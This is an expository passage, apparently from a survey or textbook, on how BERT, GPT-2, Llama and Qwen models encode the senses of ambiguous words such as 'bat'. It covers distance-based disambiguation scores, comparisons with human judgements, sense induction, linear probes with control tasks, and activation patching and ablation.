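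The survey by Rogers and colleagues reported that other early work on BERT found clusters of this looser kind. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and measured the cosine distance between the averages, to see whether related senses lay closer together. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021) used an algorithm to group the occurrences of ambiguous nouns by their BERT vectors. The algorithm separated homonyms with high confidence, along with some types of related senses, but consistently failed to separate other types. Such clusters also allow nearest-neighbour classification with BERT to work.

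Occurrences of a word can also cluster because of the sentences they appear in. Ethayarajh found that in BERT the vectors of words in the same sentence were more similar than those of random words at every layer, whereas in GPT-2 they were hardly more similar at all. Part of the distance between two occurrences of "bat" in BERT may therefore come from a difference shared by every word in their sentences, and a measure of sense has to remove that part.

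### The disambiguation score

Ma and colleagues designed a score that compares distances within a sense to distances across senses and corrects both. They used 100 English homonyms, with ten sentences for each of two senses, and read the states at every layer of 21 models from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models have between about 100 million and 8 billion parameters. One of them, a Chinese version of BERT, was left out of the English tests. If a tokenizer split a homonym, they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

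They first convert each cosine into an angular similarity,

$$\text{AngSim} = 90 - \frac{180}{\pi}\arccos(\cos(u,v)),$$

which is 90 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The reason is that equal steps in cosine are not equal steps in angle. Going from 0 to 0.1 closes the angle by 5.7 degrees, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 closes it by 11.

For each homonym and layer they average this quantity over pairs of sentences with the same sense, giving $S_{\text{same}}$, and over pairs with different senses, giving $S_{\text{cross}}$. They then need to know how alike any two words in those sentences would be. For each pair of sentences they draw a random word from each, leaving out the homonym, and repeat this 30 times. The averages are the baselines $B_{\text{same}}$ and $B_{\text{cross}}$, and the disambiguation score is

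$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}}).$$

Suppose two uses of "bat" have a cosine of 0.80 if they share a sense and 0.60 if they do not. The angles are 36.9 and 53.1 degrees, and subtracting them from 90 gives angular similarities of 53.1 and 36.9. If the baselines are equal, they cancel out and the score is about 16. Now suppose the baselines differ because texts about caves resemble one another, and the other words in the sentences have an average similarity of 30 within a sense and 26 across senses. The score drops to about 12, because 4 of the 16 degrees would have appeared for any word in those sentences.

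Only the difference between the two baselines affects the score, so a component that all states share cancels out because it raises both baselines equally. But the shared component also shrinks the angles between states, and subtraction doesn't correct for that. If the states in the "bat" example have equal lengths and all gain the same extra component, twice as long as the original vectors and at right angles to them, the cosines become 0.96 and 0.92. The score falls from 16.3 to 6.8, although the senses are arranged as before. A difference in score between two models, or between two layers, may therefore partly reflect how narrow their cones are.

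The highest-scoring model was deberta-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, at 25.32. The table gives each selected model's best score and the layer where it occurred.

| Model | Context it can use | Best score | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| deberta-v3-large | both sides | 25.32 | 12 of 24 |
| bert-large-uncased | both sides | 20.81 | 15 of 24 |
| roberta-large | both sides | 13.04 | 21 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | earlier text | 16.87 | 6 of 32 |
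| gpt2-xl | earlier text | 15.83 | 48 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | earlier text | 15.11 | 8 of 28 |

The depth at which models separate the senses best varies. The Llama and Qwen models peaked in the first two fifths of their layers and then declined, while gpt2-xl peaked in its last layer. Larger models did not reliably separate the senses better. Llama-3.2-3B scored 16.86, practically the same as the 8-billion-parameter version, and the three Qwen models did not differ significantly. In the GPT-2 family, however, the two largest models scored well above the two smaller ones.

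Half of the homonyms have two senses with the same part of speech, such as "bat" (the animal and the club). The other half have senses with different parts of speech, such as "fly" (the insect and the movement), and the models separated these more strongly. In nearly every model, part of speech made the most difference at an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score. Ma and colleagues infer that models use grammatical information early and add other information later. They contrast this with people, in whom homonyms that cross parts of speech produce more brain activity, which suggests more effort. But brain activity measures the effort of reaching an interpretation, whereas the score measures how far apart the resulting states are, so a distinction could take people more effort and still be clear once they have made it.

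Scores for Chinese homonyms were lower throughout; the highest was 10.56, for a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because many of the models were trained mostly on English text and because single Chinese characters are ambiguous. The part-of-speech effect was also weaker in Chinese, which rarely marks plurals or tenses with endings.

### Late cues and the lead of bidirectional models

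Ma and colleagues conclude that bidirectional models represent homonyms better than much larger decoder models. DeBERTa's lead over Llama is large, but the position of the words that indicate the sense could account for some of it. They asked GPT-4o for sentences of about 15 words and did not specify that these cues should come before the ambiguous word. One of the sentences for "lean" in the sense of having little flesh begins "The lean wolves hunted in packs". At "lean", Llama can use only the preceding word, "The", while DeBERTa can also use "wolves" and the later mention of "slender bodies". In another sentence, about a diet of lean meats, "diet" comes before "lean", so both models can use it.

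When the cue to a word's sense comes after the word, a decoder model has not yet read it when it represents the word. This lowers the model's score because different senses are harder to separate, and because occurrences of the same sense are less alike when only some have a cue before them. The number of the 2,000 English sentences with late cues is unknown, so the size of the advantage for models that read the whole sentence is also unknown. Comparisons among decoder models are safer, since they all lack the same cues.

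Access to later text does not guarantee a high score. roberta-large is bidirectional and scored below every Llama and Qwen model, and xlm-roberta-base, a multilingual model, reached only 7.82. A fairer comparison would recalculate the scores from sentences where the cue comes first.

### Comparing distances with human judgements

The disambiguation score treats two uses of a word as either the same sense or different senses. People's judgements are more graded, and several studies have tested whether the distances between a word's vectors match those judgements. Trott and Bergen used the RAW-C sentences for 112 words, including the four for "bat". They measured the cosine distance between the target word's vectors in each pair of sentences and compared the distances with students' ratings of relatedness.

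They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. BERT's distances correlated with the ratings at −0.58 and ELMo's at −0.53. These values are negative because a larger distance should go with a lower rating. One student's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.79. The distances from both models together explained 37% of the variation in the average ratings. Two labels, whether a pair shared a sense and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous, together explained 66%. Adding the distances to these labels raised the figure to 71%, so the distances contained some graded information that the labels lacked.

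The distances implied less relatedness than the students reported for pairs like "fruit bat" and "furry bat", and more for pairs like "fruit bat" and "baseball bat". Trott and Bergen suggest that people rely on categories, however fuzzy, that shrink differences within a sense and exaggerate those between senses. A simple shared component can't explain the mismatch. In the earlier example it shrank the cosine distances from 0.20 and 0.40 to 0.04 and 0.08, and a proportional change like this affects neither the rank correlation nor the share of variation explained. Agreement with human ratings is therefore in one respect a safer basis for comparing models than the disambiguation score.

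It is less clear whether distances distinguish unrelated senses from related ones. The students distinguished them sharply, but Trott and Bergen found no reliable difference in BERT or ELMo. Nair and colleagues had earlier found one in BERT. Trott and Bergen suggest that the results may differ because that study used natural sentences from SemCor, whereas the RAW-C sentences usually differ by one word. Natural sentences about the animal and the club probably also differ more in topic than sentences about two related senses, which could increase the distance between the homonym's senses.

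Haber and Poesio found that BERT-large places related senses of a word closer together than unrelated ones. They wrote short sentences for 28 polysemous nouns, some of which also have an unrelated sense, and collected similarity ratings from online workers. For instance, "newspaper" means the organisation in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and the object in "The newspaper got wet from the rain". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.73 for different but related senses and 0.17 for unrelated ones. The corresponding cosines in the model's last layer were 0.72 and 0.44, so unrelated senses were much closer together in the model than in people's ratings.

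BERT-large's similarities, computed from its last four layers, had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the ratings. Averaging fixed word2vec vectors for all the words in each sentence gave a correlation of only 0.21, so the choice of surrounding words alone does not explain the result. Haber and Poesio also used a less direct test, in which people rated sentences that force two readings onto one word, such as one saying that a newspaper fired its editor and got wet. BERT-large's correlation with these ratings was 0.55. They had to drop GPT-2 because each sentence began with "The" and the noun, so GPT-2 produced the same states for the noun in every context.

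In Spanish, Rivière and colleagues found almost the same gap between models and people. They tested BETO, a 12-layer Spanish version of BERT, on their 812 sentence pairs. Its distances separated same-sense from different-sense pairs best at layer 5 and predicted human ratings best at layer 7, though layer 5 was nearly as good. The correlation at layer 7 had a magnitude of 0.58, compared with 0.77 between one person's ratings and the rest. Every Spanish model they tested also made the same errors as BERT in English. They suggest this may be because the input embedding mixes all of a word's meanings and the model never fully separates them. If so, the state for "bat" in "fruit bat" would still contain some of the club sense. The distances are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

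Rivière and colleagues found no relation between a model's size and its fit with the Spanish ratings. In English, larger models clearly fit better, with the share of variation explained rising by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The Spanish models also differed in training text and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The English results are for bidirectional models, so they don't conflict with the flat scores of the Llama and Qwen families.

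### Why multilingual models do worse

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) used the English and Spanish ratings to test whether multilingual models distinguish word senses less well than monolingual ones. They compared ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual models, all bidirectional because the Spanish cues follow the noun. At equal size and depth, the share of variation in human ratings explained by distances was 0.16 lower for the multilingual models.

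Trott and Rivière considered three possible reasons. A multilingual model has to fit more words into the same number of dimensions, so its states may be less spread out. Its attention heads may be less able to pick out cues in each language. And its vocabulary covers many languages, so it splits more words into pieces. They found that multilingual models had less spread-out states and split more words in both languages, but attended less to the cue only in Spanish. A statistical model with all three factors predicted performance so well that adding a variable for whether a language model was multilingual made the fit worse.

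Trott and Rivière stress that the three factors are correlates. In the combined analysis, more attention to the cue unexpectedly went with a worse fit to human ratings. Better models may spread their attention more widely, or the strongest attention weight in a layer may be a poor measure of how much a model uses the cue. The result for word splitting also has two possible explanations. If "murciélago", the Spanish word for the animal "bat", became three tokens, the model might represent its meaning less well, or it might represent the meaning well in the last token, and averaging the three vectors would blur it. None of the models is close to the current state of the art, so the size of the penalty in recent multilingual models has yet to be measured.

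### Finding senses without a list

All these studies start from known senses and check whether the distances agree with them. Word sense induction instead starts from unlabeled occurrences of a word, groups them by similarity, and treats each group as a sense. This should be easy if hidden states form a clear cluster for each sense, but Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, found that no method without access to a dictionary did better than putting all occurrences of a word into one group.

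Part of the explanation is that the test changed. Older test sets consisted mostly of ambiguous words, so the program did not have to determine which words are ambiguous. Mosolova and colleagues instead started from the verbs, nouns and adjectives that occur at least twice in SemCor, and picked words at random until they had about 10,000 occurrences for each part of speech. Many of these words have only one sense, and others have one sense that is far more common than the rest.

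Their measure, B-cubed, combines precision and recall, each averaged over all occurrences. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of that sense's occurrences that are in the group. Suppose a text uses "bat" nine times for the animal and once for the club. A single group has perfect recall and a precision of 0.82, for a combined score of 0.90. A program that isolates the club but divides the animal occurrences into three equal groups has perfect precision and a recall of 0.4, for a combined score of 0.57. Splitting a common sense can therefore lower the score much more than missing a rare one.

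On the final test data, putting all of a word's occurrences in one group scored 74.4 out of 100. The best method without a dictionary, which clustered BERT-large's vectors after adding up to 150 extra sentences per word, scored 74.0. A method that used Wiktionary to train the model further, link examples of the same sense and set the number of groups scored 76.0. In the development data, clustering the original BERT vectors could match the single-group score only for verbs, which have the most senses.

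Mosolova and colleagues also asked language models to sort all the sentences for a word by sense. On the development data, GPT-4o scored 66.9 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2, while putting all of a word's sentences in one group scored 73.6. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences. The scores depend on how well the models handle long lists as well as on any ability to distinguish senses, and both models are well behind current ones.

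The poor results for induction are compatible with high disambiguation scores. Ma and colleagues chose words with two unrelated senses and used ten sentences for each sense, so same-sense states only had to be closer on average. Induction also requires deciding whether a gap between two groups of states marks a new sense or just another kind of context, and the distances don't provide a threshold for that decision. SemCor's labels also follow WordNet's fine distinctions, so a word like "bat", which has unrelated senses, should be among the easier cases.

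### Separation without use, closeness without loss

Measuring distances requires no training and can show that the context has changed the state at "bat". With a control such as the "coat" sentences, it can also show that the change reflects more than the place.

The distance between the vectors for two occurrences of a word cannot establish that the model uses the difference between them. Cosine similarity depends on every coordinate of the two vectors, including any that later layers ignore. Rivière and colleagues therefore describe their analyses as correlational and recommend experiments that alter the model's activations.

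A small distance is just as hard to interpret. Two states of length 10 might be identical except in one coordinate, which is 1 for the animal and −1 for the club. Their cosine would be 0.98, yet that coordinate would identify the sense every time, and the next layer could amplify it. Llama's later layers may therefore still encode the sense, even though its score declines after layer 6. They may have added so much other information, such as that needed to predict the next word, that the sense accounts for a smaller part of the vector. The states that Scott and colleagues measured likewise grew more alike in the late layers while the predictions grew further apart.

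Only a distance of exactly zero, as with GPT-2 on Haber and Poesio's sentences, shows that the vectors don't distinguish a word's senses. At any other distance, a few directions that hardly affect the cosine may still encode the sense. A trained classifier can find such directions because it learns how much weight to give each coordinate.

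## Classifiers that read the sense from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a word, such as the sense of "bat", from the model's hidden state. Because it learns a weight for each coordinate, a probe is more sensitive than a distance measure. It also gives misleading results more easily, because it will use any difference between the two sets of sentences, including differences unrelated to sense.

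### Training a probe on "bat"

Suppose a researcher has 200 sentences in which "bat" means the animal and 200 in which it means the club, all with the cue before "bat" so that a decoder model can use it. The researcher runs the model on each sentence and saves the hidden state at "bat" from one layer, such as layer 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 400 vectors of 4,096 numbers, each labeled "animal" or "club". The researcher sets aside a quarter of the sentences for testing, preferably ones with cue words that occur nowhere else in the set, and fits the classifier on the other 300.

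The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which computes

$$p(\text{animal}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $b$ sets the threshold. Training adjusts both to give the correct labels high probabilities. The probe outputs "animal" if $w\cdot h+b$ is positive, so its output depends only on how far the state $h$ lies along the direction $w$. The probe can separate two states that have a cosine of 0.98 and differ in a single coordinate, because it can put all its weight on that coordinate.

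Some studies fit the weights by ridge regression instead, which needs no gradual training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives the solution as

$$W = (X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the hidden states, $Y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Some such penalty is useful because the states have far more coordinates than there are sentences. With 4,096 coordinates and 300 sentences, a linear classifier can nearly always reproduce any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training sentences is therefore worthless as evidence, and only the unseen sentences count.

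The researcher then repeats the procedure with a new probe at every layer. At the input embedding, accuracy should be no better than chance, since every "bat" has the same vector there (unless the model has already added information about position). Accuracy can rise once attention has added information from the cue to that vector. On 40 test sentences, a probe with chance accuracy gets 26 or more right about once in 25 attempts, so one such score among 32 layers would not be surprising. The researcher should therefore use a separate set of sentences to choose the best layer.

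### Nearest neighbours, the version without training

Nearest-neighbour classification skips the fitting. In one form, which Loureiro and colleagues used on CoarseWSD-20, a new occurrence gets the sense with the closest average state. This is still a linear classifier. If $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the averages for the animal and the club, a state $h$ is closer to $\mu_a$ in ordinary distance exactly when

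$$h\cdot(\mu_a-\mu_c) > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_a\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\right).$$

The difference between the averages serves as $w$. This method can't learn to ignore a noisy coordinate, but it is also much less able to fit accidental patterns in the training sentences.

In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) compared each new occurrence of a word with individual labelled occurrences. They joined the states from BERT-large's last four layers into one vector and found the labelled example of the same word with the smallest cosine distance. A researcher can therefore look up the sentence behind each decision. They also let several neighbours vote, but never more than the number of examples of the word's rarest sense. If the training data had only three examples of "bat" as a club, at most three neighbours would vote, so the animal sense couldn't win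 just because it had more examples.

The table gives their F1 scores with a single neighbour on four older test sets with WordNet senses. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals accuracy when a method gives one answer for every occurrence. Flair, like ELMo, is an older model built from recurrent networks. For each SemEval set, the table shows results with the training corpus that worked better for BERT.

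| Test set | Always the dominant sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| SensEval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

On the two SensEval sets, BERT beat the best earlier systems, which had reached 66.9 and 73.4. Those sets include training sentences, on average 11 and 33 per sense. The SemEval sets include none, so Wiedemann and colleagues used other corpora with about five to seven examples per sense, and the method scored well below the best systems. They conclude that with few examples, the nearest sentence may be nearest for reasons other than the sense. Voting among the ten nearest sentences raised the SensEval-3 score slightly, to 80.1. A trained network that used BERT's vectors as input had already reached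 90.6 and 71.4 on the SemEval sets. That system also merged related sense labels, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the vectors contained more information about sense than the nearest-neighbour method could retrieve.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) tried the averaging form on BERT-base in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They computed the averages from SemCor and scored 71.1 on a standard collection of test sets, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the dominant sense and 70.1 for ELMo. The margin over the dominant sense is small partly because the method also chooses that sense for words missing from SemCor. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) compares layers by computing new averages at each one, and avoids this problem by testing only occurrences whose senses all appear in the training data.

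BERT's upper layers gave the best results. Coenen and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. When Loureiro and colleagues ran the test on 14,645 labelled words from another corpus, the upper layers again beat the lower ones. Mosolova and colleagues, who grouped occurrences without labels, did best with layers 10 and 11 of the 12 in BERT-base.

### Does sense occupy a small part of the vector?

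A hidden state also carries grammar, position and much else. Coenen and colleagues asked whether the information about sense sits in a subspace, a limited set of directions within the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's states. They trained a matrix $B$ that projects each state down to $m$ dimensions, with an objective that was roughly to minimise

$$\underset{\text{different sense}}{\text{mean}}\cos(Bu,Bv)\;-\;\underset{\text{same sense}}{\text{mean}}\cos(Bu,Bv).$$

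Without a limit on how far the averages could move, training only pushed apart clusters that were already well separated. They therefore kept each average within 0.1 of its starting value. After the projection, they classified by nearest average as before and compared each trained matrix with a random one of the same size.

| Dimensions kept | Trained projection (%) | Random projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
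| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The trained projection was no less accurate than the original vectors, with a sixth of the dimensions. This fits the idea of a small subspace for sense, but the random projection's results weaken the case. A random projection roughly preserves the distances between points, so 128 arbitrary directions already gave 69.6%, and training added less than two points. The trained projection has a clearer lead at 16 dimensions, but its accuracy there is barely higher than always choosing the dominant sense would give. The projection improved accuracy more in earlier layers, so those layers contain information about sense that distances between the original vectors only partly reflect.

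The matrix $B$ was the same for every word, but each word had its own averages. Within the 128 dimensions, the line between the two senses of "bat" could therefore point in a different direction from the line for "crane", so the result doesn't show that the two words share a direction that separates animals from objects. One direction is enough to separate the two senses of "bat", but the projection had more dimensions because it had to work for thousands of senses at once.

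### Few examples and new texts

WordNet's fine distinctions lower the scores in both 2019 studies. CoarseWSD-20 uses clearly distinct senses, and BERT-large averages 95.8% on it, which shows how much of the earlier error came from the labels. Loureiro and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The nearest-average method had a macro-F1 of 96.4 with the full training set and 94.4 with 1% of it. For "crane", 1% is about four sentences, and the score fell only from 96.7 to 96.4. A version of BERT that they trained further on the task dropped from 95.1 to 74.2.

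If four sentences are enough to place the averages, the difference between the bird and the machine must be large compared with the other variation in BERT's states. It could still be a difference of topic, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. Loureiro and colleagues kept the averages from Wikipedia sentences and tested them on SemCor and the older test sets. BERT-large averaged 93.8% over seven words. It made no errors on "bank", "chair", "pitcher" or "club", and scored 73.1% on "square". The cues in news and fiction differ from those in an encyclopedia, so the averages can't depend entirely on Wikipedia's phrasing. However, the test is small, with 221 occurrences in total and only 13 of "club", and texts about money resemble each other whatever their source.

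### Probes on decoder models

All these results concern BERT and its contemporaries. Much less work has been done on decoder models, which include nearly all of today's large language models. Scott and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that earlier probing of sense had mostly used bidirectional models. They did not establish whether a linear probe could read the sense at a given layer of GPT-2, Llama or Qwen, and left training a probe at each layer to future work.

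Neither of the nearest equivalents probes for word sense at every layer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B and a related model with 1.3 billion parameters. For WiC, one of their tasks, they gave the classifier the cosine similarity of the word's two hidden states, the difference between them, or both states joined together. But they read only the final layer, and in many WiC pairs the cue to the sense comes after the word, so a decoder model's state for that word cannot reflect it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* covers every layer of modern models with both linear and larger probes, but these predict a word's base form and inflection, such as plural or past tense, rather than its sense.

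Probing each layer for the sense of individual words would show whether Llama's later layers still encode the sense, which can't be determined from the shrinking distances in those layers alone. If the probe's accuracy fell at the same layers, the model would be losing the information, or at least encoding it in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Scott and colleagues found that predictions diverge late, which makes it more likely that accuracy would stay high.

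### Control tasks and the size of the probe

A high score might reflect the probe's capacity to learn the task rather than information already in the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's states, then trained them again after assigning each word form a random part of speech. A probe can fit the random labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

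A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but much higher on the random ones (92.8%). The larger probe's accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any labels. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered random-label accuracy to 80.6%, but real-label accuracy only to 97.2%. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

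This is a reason to start with a linear probe for "bat". If the hidden state at "bat" encoded the place and the verb separately, a larger probe could learn which combinations go with which sense, even if the model had never combined them. A linear probe is less able to combine them itself, although it can still rely on a single cue that strongly indicates the sense.

Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't carry over, because it would give every "bat" the same label and a probe could score 100% by ignoring its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related objection that the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, since "love" is always a noun or always a verb there, whereas real labels vary with context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity measures the probe alone, because accuracy on the control task dropped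 substantially when its probes used hidden states from a model with random weights. The control score thus depends on how easily the states reveal a word's identity as well as on the size of the probe.

Giving each "bat" sentence its own random label wouldn't help either, because no rule would connect the training labels to the test labels and any probe would score at chance on new sentences. A useful control has to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success on a task from states within a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position,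 which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which states are labelled as successes.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than the position.

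In a "bat" experiment, the place mentioned in the sentence, such as a cave or a dugout, can take the role of the position. Suppose "bat" means the animal in 80% of the cave sentences and the club in 80% of the dugout sentences. Shuffling the labels within each group keeps those percentages, so a probe that uses only the place will do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. But if "bat" always means the animal in the cave sentences, shuffling their labels changes nothing. No relabelling can then separate the place from the sense, and the researcher needs other sentences, such as ones that mention a cave but use "bat" to mean the club.

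*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses such sentences, though not to study word senses. Its probes predict what capabilities a request calls for, in three respects. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a bag-of-words classifier. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the bag-of-words classifier to 38.6%. The results for Qwen 3 8B were similar. The probes had clearly learned more than the vocabulary, but they lost about a third of their accuracy when the vocabulary was misleading. A "bat" probe with 94% accuracy on ordinary sentences could depend just as much on typical cues.

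### Would a probe trained on "crane" work on "bat"?

A probe that succeeds on "bat" may rely on a direction specific to that word, such as one that separates the animal from baseball, or on a general direction that separates animals from objects for any word. To distinguish the two, a researcher can train an animal-or-object probe on "crane" (bird or machine) and "mouse" (rodent or device), then test whether it transfers to "bat" without further training.

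None of the studies above includes this test, though two come close. Feng and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a noun in a five-word sentence refers to something animate. Because the probe has to work across many nouns, it must find something more general than a direction for one word. But most nouns are animate or inanimate in every context, so the probe could read animacy from the noun's identity, which doesn't help with "bat". They could also predict the noun's animacy from BERT's states at any word of the sentence, so success at "bat" in BERT doesn't show that the information is specific to that word. Probes on the unmodified Llama models had severe difficulty at words before the noun, as one would expect. The WiC probe is also general, since one classifier serves all words, but it detects whether two senses differ and not which sense is which.

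Two training words are too few for a fair test, because many of the thousands of directions will separate the senses of both "crane" and "mouse" by accident and fail on other words. A better design would collect perhaps ten words with an animal sense and an object sense, including "seal", "kite" (bird or toy) and "drill" (monkey or tool), and test the classifier on each word after training it on the others. Unambiguous nouns such as "dog" and "hammer" could provide more training examples.

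The threshold needs attention as well. If $m$ is the average of all the "bat" states, with both senses equally represented, then

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot m + w\cdot(h-m).$$

The first term is the same in every "bat" sentence. If the word form is biased towards the animal sense, perhaps because that sense is dominant, this term may be so large that the probe labels every sentence "animal". Its accuracy would then be 50% even if it ranked all the animal sentences above all the club sentences. Subtracting $m$ from each state, or using AUROC, corrects for this.

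Successful transfer would show that the direction isn't specific to "bat", but it could still be a general direction for texts about animals. The control with "coat" applies here too. If the transferred probe also ranks a coat in a cave as more animal-like than a coat in a dugout, it's responding to the surrounding words. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a toy, a machine and a club may have too little in common to form one class. If the probe transferred to every word except "bat", while a probe trained on "bat" worked well, a direction specific to that word would be the more likely explanation.

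Both possibilities can be true. To check, the researcher can remove the component of each "bat" state that lies along the general direction and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still separates the animal from the club, the state contains sense information beyond the general contrast. The model may use either kind of information, both, or neither, and the researcher can find out only by changing the states while the model runs.

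## Replacing and removing activations to see what the model uses

To test whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the model's internal values while it runs and compare its predictions with and without the change. They either replace a value with one from another sentence, which is called activation patching, or remove it, which is called ablation.

### Copying one "bat" into another sentence

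Activation patching needs two sentences that use "bat" in different senses but at the same position, such as "In the cave he saw the bat" and "In the dugout he saw the bat". The researcher first runs the model on both sentences and saves the hidden states at "bat". The researcher then runs the dugout sentence again, but at one layer, say layer 10, overwrites the state at "bat" with the one from the cave sentence:

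$$h_{10}^{\text{dugout}}(\text{bat}) \;\leftarrow\; h_{10}^{\text{cave}}(\text{bat}).$$

The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now predicts words that normally follow the cave sentence, the copied state contained information that the model uses for its prediction. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where copying changes the prediction.

Researchers usually copy activations in both directions between two contexts. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, a 2023 study of bidirectional models, swapped states between contexts to trace how information from a context word reaches a masked word, and averaged the effects of the two swaps. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which studies models that handle both text and images, also checks that copying a state back into its own run changes nothing.

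*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the choice of the second sentence determines what the experiment tests. The cave and dugout sentences differ in both the place and the sense of "bat", so the copied state may transfer either. To separate the two, the researcher can also copy the state from "In the belfry he saw the bat" into the cave sentence, which changes the place but keeps the sense. Copying from the dugout sentence must have a clearly larger effect than this to count as evidence that the sense matters.

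The result also depends on where the researcher reads the prediction. Suppose both sentences continue with ", and it", and the researcher reads the prediction at "it". The copied state can affect the prediction only if a later token attends to "bat" in one of the remaining layers. A copy made after the last layer has no effect, because no attention step remains to pass it to later tokens.

But if the researcher reads the prediction at "bat" itself, copying the final state from the cave sentence reproduces that sentence's prediction exactly, because the model computes its next-word prediction from that state. This would happen whether or not the state contained anything about the animal.

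### KL divergence and ablation

To measure how far a prediction has moved, many studies use KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\bigl[\ln P(x) - \ln Q(x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ runs over all the tokens that could come next.

Suppose only "flew" and "broke" could follow "bat". If the cave sentence gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the dugout sentence gives 0.2 and 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.83. KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51, but the reverse is 0.37.

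KL divergence measures every difference between two predictions, including differences unrelated to the word's sense. If one sentence makes a comma more likely after "bat" and the other makes a full stop more likely, the divergence rises, although neither punctuation mark fits the animal sense better than the club sense. A more specific measure would compare the probabilities of words that fit only one sense.

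Ablation replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many sentences. Zeros can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so its predictions may fail for reasons unrelated to "bat". An average is usually closer to normal values. If it is taken over equal numbers of animal and club sentences, it also doesn't indicate which sense the current sentence uses.

Researchers can remove, or ablate, a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. If the model then distinguishes the senses less well, it needed that component, but perhaps only for a general purpose such as recognising the word. Ablating comparable components as a control helps rule this out. If nothing changes, the component may still have contributed, because other components may be able to replace it.

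### Distances, swaps and ablations in three decoder models

Scott and colleagues replaced and removed activations in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B to examine how the models distinguish the senses of a word. They collected 190 candidate sentence pairs for homonyms and 97 for polysemous words with a newer sense, such as "mouse". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. For the replacements, they wrote a separate set of pairs in which the ambiguous word had the same position in both sentences.

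They kept a pair for a given model only if its next-token predictions differed enough between the two sentences. The KL divergence had to exceed 0.5 for the layer measurements and 1.0 for the swaps. For the swaps, the model's ten most likely tokens also had to overlap by less than 40%. These are the numbers of pairs that remained:

| Experiment and type of word | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
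|---|---|---|---|
| Layer measurements, homonyms | 167 | 166 | 156 |
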